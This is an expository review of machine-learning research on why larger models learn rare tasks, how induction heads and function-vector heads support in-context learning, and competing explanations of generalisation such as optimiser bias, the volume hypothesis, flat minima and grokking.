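Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ask in *Why Larger Models Learn More* whether a small model with unlimited data could catch up with a large one. They start from the scaling law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which unlimited data removes the data term but leaves the size term, A/N^a. A larger model trained with the best balance of size and data still has both terms, which add up to (1 + a/b) × A/N^a. With the corrected constants this is 1.95 × A/N^a, so a model about seven times larger reaches a loss that the smaller one could never reach.

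Huang and colleagues use exponents that differ from the published ones, but this doesn't affect their conclusion. Their argument assumes that the scaling law extends to unlimited data, and they acknowledge that it may not. This first step also only restates the law, without identifying what larger models learn that smaller ones can't, or how they learn it.

Their proposed mechanism begins with competition for capacity. They analysed a simple network that learns many regression tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features, the patterns it uses to make predictions. The network that minimises total loss keeps the features with the highest utility:

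utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

For example, suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, while a network with room for five also begins to learn the rare task. The smaller network could easily have represented the rare task, but the common task's four features had higher utility.

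This would allow individual abilities to appear at particular model sizes while the total loss falls smoothly, since each rare feature contributes little to that loss. It also fits the fine-tuning results, because fine-tuning adds examples of a task, which makes the task more frequent and lets a smaller model learn it.

The second part of the mechanism is forgetting. A small network learns a little from each example of a rare task, but updates from the common tasks overwrite that progress before the next example arrives. A larger network has already learned most of what the common tasks require, so those tasks produce weaker updates and the network keeps more of what it learned about the rare task.

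Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding examples of the rare task for a number of steps and then presenting all the missed examples together, which kept the total number the same. Longer gaps reduced learning at every network width, and much more steeply in narrow networks. The scaling law doesn't predict this, because it doesn't account for the order of the data.

They then pre-trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial comparison and modular-addition tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also answered examples they had not seen in training, so they had not simply memorised the data. Longer gaps between groups of examples again made learning worse, even when the overall frequency was the same.

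They also checked whether updates from ordinary text interfered with the comparison task, by measuring how closely the direction of those updates matched the direction relevant to the task. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely between batches, and was almost zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. This suggests that interference limits learning in the smaller model, but unrelated directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher-dimensional spaces, so a larger model would probably show less overlap even if interference did not limit learning.

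The spacing experiments test a mechanism because they change the model's opportunity to forget while holding its size and the total amount of data fixed. However, grouping the examples also replaces many small updates with a few larger ones, which could also affect the results. A more direct test would protect the relevant parameters of a small model from updates by other tasks and check whether it learns the rare task. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence that size helps by reducing interference.

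Even then, the mechanism might account for only part of the scaling law. The inserted tasks were three tokens long, and the largest model was small by current standards. Huang and colleagues think their account complements two others, that larger models can represent more functions and that they learn more from each example. The addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues seems to fit the first, because one-layer networks failed on longer numbers no matter how wide they were.

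On this account, overall loss also may not show whether a model has learned a rare task. A task that makes up a millionth of the training data barely affects the average loss, so two models could have nearly the same loss even if only one has learned it. By contrast, the nine tests that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used cover common sense and general knowledge, which probably come up often in web text.

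## Can an ability be traced to a structure that forms inside the network?

Researchers also look inside networks to see what changes when an ability appears. One much-studied ability is *in-context learning*, in which a model improves at a task from examples in the prompt while its parameters stay fixed. For example, a capable language model will probably continue "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late". Developers don't have to train for this separately, because it arises from ordinary next-token prediction.

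### How an induction head continues a pattern

Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of ways to alter trained models, divide an attention head into two parts. One assigns a weight to each earlier token, and the other determines what information the head moves from those tokens to the current position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explained how two heads in different layers can together continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a story has already mentioned "the Dursleys", which the tokeniser splits into "D", "urs" and "leys", the heads can predict "leys" when the text reaches "D", "urs" again.

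1. A head in an early layer has copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of the earlier "leys" carries a record that "urs" came before it.
2. At the new "urs", a head in a later layer looks for a position whose record matches the current token, and finds the earlier "leys".
3. This later head, the *induction head*, copies "leys" to the current position, which makes it a more probable next token.

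The procedure works whatever the tokens are, so researchers test for it by giving the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. They count a head as an induction head if, in the copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more probable. Ordinary one-layer networks never develop induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. GPT-2 seems to have a second version, in which the earlier head copies the position of the previous "urs" and the later head attends to the position after it.

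### How strong is the evidence?

Olsson and her co-authors at Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In large models, the heads would have to match tokens with similar meanings as well as identical ones. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They also rated each line of evidence for their claim separately for small networks with only attention layers, small networks that also have MLP layers (which process each token separately), and large models.

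| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together | medium, correlation | medium, correlation | medium, correlation |
| A change of architecture shifts both | medium, intervention | medium, intervention | weak, intervention |
| Removing the heads reduces the ability | strong, causal | medium, causal | no test |
| Some of these heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility |
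| The heads' known workings imply that they help | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | analogy |

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context, which measures in-context learning, grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. But the network may have learned at that point to combine heads across layers, which would allow other mechanisms to form as well as induction heads, and those could account for some of the gain. The evidence is also coarser for the large models, which had only about 15 saved versions each.

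To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. A head finds a token by its *key*, a list of numbers computed from that token, and they let each head mix in the key of the token before:

new key = s × key of this token + (1 − s) × key of the previous token

The network learns s, which lies between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can do what normally takes two. One-layer networks developed in-context learning, which they had not done before, and deeper networks developed it earlier. This is an intervention, but not a clean one by Woodward's standard, because the new keys could also help any other mechanism that uses the previous token.

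Ablation tests the heads more directly. In small attention-only networks, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Ablation results are harder to interpret in networks with MLPs, where the ability may depend on interactions between attention and MLP layers. Ablation can also hide a head's importance, because backup heads may take over when researchers remove the main ones (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026, *Slaying the Hydra*).

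Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, so their evidence for those models comes partly from examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the copying test also matched words between English, French and German sentences. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number stands for a combination of categories, such as a month and a fruit. On similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination. These examples show that a copying head can do more than copy, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

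Later ablations in somewhat larger models partly support the claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. But these sequences suit induction heads particularly well, so the result may not extend to tasks such as translating a word or naming its opposite.

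### A rival kind of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To test whether a head does this for naming opposites, researchers average its output over many prompts that demonstrate opposites. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and insert the average. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head's output carries information about the task. The sum of the strongest heads' average outputs is called a function vector. Inserting this vector restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in most of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied, which had 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

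The two kinds of head are mostly distinct but related. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. Yet a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction behaviour. Removing strong induction heads can therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt tested accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. When they chose which heads to remove by rank alone, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. They then removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

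Much of the disagreement between Yin and Steinhardt and Olsson and colleagues arises because the two groups measured different outcomes. When Yin and Steinhardt used the loss-based measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two measures evidently capture different abilities. Predicting a name that appeared 400 tokens earlier lowers the loss late in a text, but it doesn't require the model to infer a task from examples.

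The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt picked those heads by their effect on answers to example-based prompts, and picked induction heads by their attention patterns on random sequences. They used separate sets of tasks for selection and testing, but the method for selecting function-vector heads was still much closer to the final test. I think the result is good evidence that larger models don't need pure copying heads to learn from a few examples. It's weaker as an explanation of how they learn, because the definition of a function-vector head covers what its output can do but not how the head produces it.

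Induction heads may develop into function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt studied seven models from the Pythia family, whose developers published versions saved throughout training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads early on, and lost that behaviour as the new one developed. The researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

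Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy, which is simpler, helps a network learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. Some function-vector heads never went through a copying stage, though, so this can't be the only route. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still did considerable harm, which is hard to explain if heads matter because they combine the two. A direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

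### Changing the data while the heads form

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did intervene during training, by changing the data. They began with influence functions, which estimate how much some quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. The quantity is usually the model's loss on a test example, but Chen and his co-authors used the strength of a particular head:

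influence of example z = −(gradient of the loss on z) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the head's score)

The influence calculation uses the Hessian (H), which describes how the loss surface curves, and covers only the parameters of the attention head being studied. The most influential training examples for induction heads were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless strings of repeated letters. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

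An influence score is only an estimate, so the researchers retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form. In some runs they ignored the most influential examples, up to 10% of the data, which delayed or weakened the heads. In others they included those examples twice, and the heads formed sooner. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. In-context learning, on a loss-based measure like that of Olsson and colleagues, rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

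This is better evidence than the original correlation, because the researchers caused the change in the heads. But the data could also have affected the ability in another way. Training on repetitive text reinforces every way of using repetition, so it may strengthen other heads or the MLP layers along with the induction heads, and all of these could improve predictions late in a text. Random examples rule out the amount of data as the explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of repetition on one kind of head. Chen and his co-authors accept that there may be hidden confounders, and note that an example can influence an induction head indirectly, through the earlier heads that supply its input.

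Yin and Steinhardt's ablations give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In their models below 160 million parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads changed the loss-based measure no more than removing random heads did. If in-context learning in the models retrained by Chen and colleagues depended entirely on induction heads, such an ablation should have had a clear effect at similar sizes. The comparison isn't exact, since one study examined finished models and the other examined them while the heads were forming. Retraining with the extra repetitive data and then disabling the induction heads could separate the routes, because any improvement that remained would have come through something else.

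The influential examples also seem to affect when the heads form more than whether they do. Models trained with and without these examples eventually reached similar head scores, and the heads continued to develop even when Chen and his co-authors ignored a random 95% of the examples during part of this period. So it would be wrong to attribute the ability itself to the repetitive 10% of the data, because much of the remaining text also contains the useful pattern, though less of it.

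The loss-based measure is another limitation. It doesn't track accuracy on example-based tasks, so these experiments don't show whether the same repetitive data would make a model better at learning a new task from its prompt.

### What a finished model uses and what drove its learning

A model might need induction heads to learn function-vector heads but not afterwards, in which case ablating them in the finished model would not reveal their role. The heads that a finished model relies on may also have formed after the ability first appeared. In the Pythia models, accuracy on example-based tasks began to rise at about the time induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads formed.

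*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes an ability that got worse before it got better. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, but early in training, Pythia models tended to choose John, the name that appears twice. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters chose the right name only 32% of the time. Its average loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period and so did not reveal the problem. A similar dip occurred in all nine additional training runs of the same model, which used different seeds, initial parameters or data orders.

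Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two processes that develop at different times. Early in training, a group of heads copies the repeated name towards the output. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the preference for the wrong name weakened. Later, another head begins to suppress the repeated name. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, this head puts 93% of its attention on the second "John", compared with less than 1% at the low point.

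To test whether the suppressing head could account for the recovery, the researchers copied the finished head's parameters into the same head of the early model and left everything else unchanged. They then measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. In the 160-million-parameter model, copying the head achieved 35% of the improvement in this difference that training would later bring. The figure was 68% in a 410-million-parameter model and 41% in a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose to 69%, 89% and 81%, respectively.

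Replacing the same head's output with an average in the finished 1-billion-parameter model still left accuracy at 99%, so ablation alone would have made the head look almost unnecessary. The transplant shows that what the head had learned was enough to correct most of the early model's wrong answers. The two results are compatible because the finished model has other components that also support the right answer.

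The transplant shows that the suppressing head's finished parameters could have produced much of the improvement in the early network. It doesn't prove that the head drove the recovery during normal training, when other parts were changing too and may have contributed just as much. Nor does it explain why copying develops first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may be useful only once something has copied the wrong name, or that the order may come from the data. They would need to alter the data or the copying heads during training to find out which. Completing this sentence is also a narrower task than learning from examples, so the study is evidence about how abilities develop in a network, but not direct evidence about in-context learning.

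### Is in-context learning a form of gradient descent?

Another proposal explains in-context learning by an algorithm instead of a particular kind of head. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, argued that a transformer can process the examples in its prompt as if it were training a small model on them. They started with linear regression. The prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict y for a new input x. If the small model is y = Wx and W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η leads to this prediction:

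prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer can compute the same sum. Attention compares the new input with each earlier one and uses the results as weights to add up the earlier values. For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4. The sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6, the right answer if y is always twice x. The layer's parameters don't change. To make the match exact, von Oswald and his co-authors had to leave out the softmax, which ordinary attention uses to turn its comparisons into weights that sum to one.

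This construction proves that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on its prompt, but not that any particular transformer does. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a layer of this kind on random regression problems. It made nearly the same predictions as a step of gradient descent, and its learned weights matched the construction. This is good evidence that these small networks use gradient descent on this task. The researchers expected this mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, though they also suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms.

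Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these networks were trained on the same kind of problem used to test them. Language models are trained on text, most of which is not a list of solved problems, so they might acquire in-context learning in another way. The researchers also point to the order of examples, which makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent because it averages over all of them. Reordering the examples in a prompt considerably changed the answers of the language model LLaMA-7B. The effect was larger than that of reordering examples in variants of gradient descent that process them in sequence.

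They also compared learning from the prompt with actual gradient descent by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight examples used in the prompt. Fine-tuning was usually less accurate. The two methods tended to favour different tokens, even among the model's ten most probable.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the narrower idea that a language model trains a small internal model on its prompt. Shen and his co-authors could not search every part of the network for such a model, so they fine-tuned one set of matrices in a middle layer and one in a deep layer as stand-ins. Their argument about the order of examples rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but a network that only approximates gradient descent could still be sensitive to order.

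Their argument about the number of zeros in the matrices is weaker. They calculated that the construction needs matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and matrices with few zeros can have the same products.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. To support it, researchers would need to find the internal model's changing parameters inside a language model trained on ordinary text, then alter them and check whether the answers change as gradient descent predicts. The evidence for induction heads is more complete because researchers have found the heads in trained language models and tested what happens without them.

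## Do the pressures of the optimiser explain why networks generalise?

Training only adjusts a network to fit its training data, yet an induction head works on text the network never saw. A large enough network could have memorised the training data instead. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and an image network still learned to fit every label. With the real labels, such networks also fit their training data perfectly, but they do well on new photographs too, which researchers call *generalisation*. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), Smith and Le found the same behaviour even in linear models with fewer than a thousand parameters.

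Many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, so something must favour the ones that generalise. A common proposal is that the optimiser does. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, calls this preference *implicit bias*, because nobody wrote it into the loss. Suppose a model has two parameters and a loss of (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The settings (1, 1) and (5, −3) both give zero loss, but gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both parameters by the same amount at every step, so it always ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights.

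Researchers have attributed generalisation in real networks to the randomness of training, its tendency to settle in flat parts of the loss surface, and weight decay. Weight decay steadily shrinks the parameters, and developers add it deliberately.

### Training without gradient noise

Networks normally learn from small random batches of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient from one batch differs from the gradient for the whole dataset, and this difference is called *gradient noise*. A popular view is that this noise helps a network generalise by moving it away from poor solutions.

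Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested whether networks can generalise without the randomness of SGD. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, first with SGD and then with the gradient computed on the whole dataset at every step. They changed the full-dataset procedure in stages until it matched SGD's test accuracy.

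| Training | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Whole dataset at each step, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as long, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also a limit on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

These runs still cropped and flipped the photographs at random. When the network instead trained on ten fixed variations of each photograph, nothing was random after the initial parameters were set, and it reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. So gradient noise was not necessary here. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient also did not substitute for small batches. One kind of noise lowered accuracy from 75% to 61%, and another raised it only to 79%.

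The penalty complicates the conclusion. It adds this to the loss:

(learning rate / 4) × average over small blocks of data of (size of the block's gradient)²

Theorists had derived the formula as an approximation to the implicit bias of SGD, so Geiping and his co-authors removed the noise but put back, by hand, a preference that SGD is supposed to have. They also kept weight decay. Their experiment is strong evidence that networks can generalise without the noise, but it doesn't rule out implicit bias or provide evidence against it.

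The penalty explains only a small part of the improvement in the table, though. Limiting the gradient had already closed about 91% of the gap, and by then the network's training loss was similar to SGD's. Most of the original gap therefore came from failing to fit the training data in 300 steps. The last stage cut errors from 6.2% to 4.3%, and the higher learning rate helped only when the penalty was present. Adding the penalty to SGD barely improved accuracy, to 95.81%, as one would expect if SGD already has this preference.

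### Finding networks without gradient descent

Researchers can also change the optimiser itself. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) describes training one image network with 13 different optimisers, 11 of them gradient-based. All 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model, so the quirks of any single optimiser can't be essential to generalisation.

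*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) trained networks without gradients. Its "guess and check" method drew every parameter at random between −1 and 1, repeating until the network classified all the training images correctly. The networks had more than 10,000 parameters and only 2 to 32 training images from two classes. A network of this size can fit those images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks found by guessing did about as well on the test images as networks trained with SGD to a similar loss.

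Their explanation is the *volume hypothesis*. Among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise take up much more space, so even a blind search usually finds one. On this view, networks generalise mainly because of their architecture.

The comparison matched networks by loss. Chiang acknowledges in slides presenting the paper that SGD would have done much better without the matching, because guess and check mostly found networks with a higher loss. If SGD generalises well partly because it keeps lowering the loss after the network classifies every training image correctly, the matching hides part of SGD's effect.

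Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem, which was that the original study's initial weights had held SGD back. They produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, it averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. The large initial weights had made the outputs so extreme that the gradient almost vanished once the network classified the training images correctly, so SGD in effect stopped early. They also found that widening the networks helped SGD but not guess and check, and that deepening them hurt both.

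These studies used tiny training sets because guessing quickly becomes impractical as the set grows. Random labels would match 32 two-class images only once in about 4 billion attempts, and each further image halves the odds. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger sets using a method from statistical physics that estimates how many parameter settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. This let them calculate the test accuracy of a typical network that fits up to 600 images in ten classes. The table shows their results for one network with about 76,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1, on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

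| Training images | Digits: typical network | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical network | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and his co-authors conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and found that typical low-loss networks often generalise at least as well as SGD networks. But the trend depends partly on how the advantage is measured. With 30 training images of digits, the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

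The same experiments provide another check on the role of gradient noise. Training on the whole dataset at each step beat training on small batches in 16 of 18 comparisons. However, every run used the same learning rate, which may have suited one method better.

Theory supports the idea that architecture can be enough, under a condition. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a large network drawn at random from all those that fit the data. If a much smaller network could also explain the data, the large one can imitate it in a vast number of ways, because many of its weights can vary without changing the answer. The number of examples it needs then grows roughly with

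small width × small depth × large width × large depth

Suppose a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data, and the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10. The product of these four numbers is 300,000, far below the large network's roughly 9 million parameters. Constants and logarithmic factors make the real requirement higher.

Gradient descent still matters despite this result. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) analysed guess and check on matrix factorisation, a simplified problem. They proved that as the network gets wider, guess and check generalises worse and is inferior to gradient descent, but that it generalises better as the network gets deeper. On this evidence, architecture explains much of generalisation, and gradient descent adds most when there are few examples.

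### Flat and sharp solutions

A solution is *flat* if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and *sharp* if they raise it a lot. The intuition behind the flatness account is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which should raise the loss less where the surface is flat.

The difficulty is that sharpness can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Take a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with a loss of (w₁w₂ − 1)². The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by 1, so they compute the same function and generalise equally well. At any such solution, the largest curvature of the loss is

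2 × (w₁² + w₂²)

Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its output. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output and zero loss. Sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.01 from the first point and to 1 from the second. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the same rescaling works on deep networks with rectifier units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Any such network has equivalents that compute the same function but are arbitrarily sharper.

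*Adaptive sharpness* avoids this by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, the largest curvature is then 4 at both points. Earlier studies of small image networks had found that this measure predicted generalisation better than ordinary sharpness.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, sharpness was either nearly uncorrelated with test error or negatively correlated, meaning that sharper models tended to make fewer errors. Across their experiments, sharpness correlated better with settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. The 56 models differed in weight decay and data augmentation, so flatness might still help when all else is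 equal, but sharpness would be little help in choosing between two finished models.

Later work also weakens the link between regularisation and flatness. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) often led to sharper solutions, sometimes with better generalisation, even though SAM was designed to find flat ones. When SAM improves a network but leaves it sharper, flatness at the final solution can't explain the improvement.

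None of this refutes the volume hypothesis. Flat regions take up more space than sharp ones, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that many small, sharp regions can together have a large volume.

### Grokking

In most training, memorisation and generalisation develop together, so it is hard to tell what drives each. Alethea Power and colleagues found an exception, which they named *grokking*, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. For example, 60 + 50 modulo 97 is 13, the remainder after dividing 110 by 97. The network soon gets every training example right but stays close to chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises abruptly.

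*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) summarises two explanations that build on each other. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the rise corresponds to the formation of a circuit based on Fourier analysis. The circuit represents each number as an angle, so sums wrap round after a full turn, much as hours do on a clock face. This explains what the finished network computes, but not why training takes so long to reach it.

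Also in 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed a reason for the delay. On their account, training finds the memorising solution first. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the general circuit once that circuit needs smaller weights than memorising does, and it slowly moves the network towards the general solution.

A network that Harwani constructed shows how weight size can separate the two solutions when flatness can't. Each input is a string of values, all +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. A memorising network has one unit for each training example and outputs zero for anything else. A generalising network needs only four units, one for each combination of the first two values. With strings of ten values and the simplest scale for the weights, the formulas give these figures for 100 training examples:

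| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature of the loss | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of squared weights | 9,200 | 16 |

Weight decay strongly favours the network that generalises, while flatness favours neither. In the two-parameter example above, by contrast, curvature is exactly twice the sum of squared weights, so nobody could tell whether flatness or small weights mattered.

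Harwani then trained one- and two-layer transformers on modular addition with weight decay, with SAM, with both, and with neither. SAM lowers the loss at the worst nearby point instead of at the current one. SAM alone made the networks much flatter, but they kept memorising. Weight decay produced grokking, and adding SAM made grokking happen up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data. SAM calculates two gradients per step, so the saving in compute is closer to twofold.

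These results show that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation in this setting. They bear less directly on a 2025 claim by Han and colleagues that flatness is necessary, because that claim is compatible with a flat network that memorises. Harwani also reports sharp networks that generalise, but whether these contradict the claim depends on how sharpness is measured. The preprint's results don't rule out that networks trained with SAM alone would have generalised eventually.

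### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without weight decay on larger training sets, while smaller ones seemed to require it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) tested intermediate sizes and found that, without weight decay, grokking sometimes began and then stopped because of rounding. A computer working with 32-bit numbers stores 1.00000004 as exactly 1. So when there are two possible answers and the right one has a raw score about 17 higher, its calculated probability can round to 1 and its loss to zero. Once this happens to many examples, their gradients disappear and learning stalls.

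This suggests that weight decay could work differently, by keeping the scores small and so preventing the rounding problem without discouraging memorisation. If grokking doesn't occur in an ablation that removes weight decay, the result is therefore consistent with Varma and colleagues' explanation but doesn't confirm it.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed a cause that doesn't involve weight decay, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In lazy training, a network fits the data by recombining the features it started with, which hardly change. In rich training, it learns new features. A network that can fit its training examples lazily will memorise early and generalise only once useful features have developed.

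The size of the weights does not explain generalisation in every case either. Harwani notes that Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) used a different optimiser and found generalising solutions with much larger weights than those at which his own networks began to generalise. He accepts that the weight threshold may depend on the optimiser, and limits his causal claim to AdamW with and without SAM.

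Each of these explanations can be right about some networks, because the accuracy curve requires only a quick way to fit the training data and a slower process that leads to a general solution. Suppose weight decay shrinks one network's weights by 0.1% per step, and the general solution takes over when they reach a quarter of their original size, after about 1,390 steps. In another network, with no weight decay, a useful feature might grow by 0.1% per step and take over when it reaches four times its original strength. This also takes about 1,390 steps, so the two accuracy curves could look identical.

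To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene on the proposed process. Holding weight size fixed should prevent grokking in the first network but not in the second, and freezing the features should do the opposite. In a related intervention, Ziming Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, text and molecules by starting with unusually large weights and controlling regularisation (*Omnigrok*, 2023). This is good evidence that weight size can cause the delay, but it doesn't show that it does so in every network that groks.

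### Do these results apply to large language models?

Most explanations based on the optimiser describe networks with far more parameters than training examples, which reach almost zero training loss. Chinchilla, by contrast, was pre-trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and its predicted loss was still 1.97. Such a model has not fitted its training text perfectly, so the question of which perfect fit the optimiser prefers doesn't arise in the same form. Grokking also depends on training long after the network has memorised the data, whereas pre-training usually repeats most of its text only a few times, if at all.

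*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that grokking could matter more as fresh text runs out and developers train for longer on the same data. The conjecture is reasonable, but modular addition has a short, exact rule for the network to find, and much of what a language model learns, such as names and dates, has no such rule. Repeated training could therefore produce a general method for arithmetic but have no similar effect on facts.

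Few studies have tested this directly on language models. Andriushchenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that sharpness did not reliably predict generalisation across their experiments. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the volume of the region around one trained network, a Pythia model with 31 million parameters. That measurement doesn't show whether generalising networks outnumber memorising ones.

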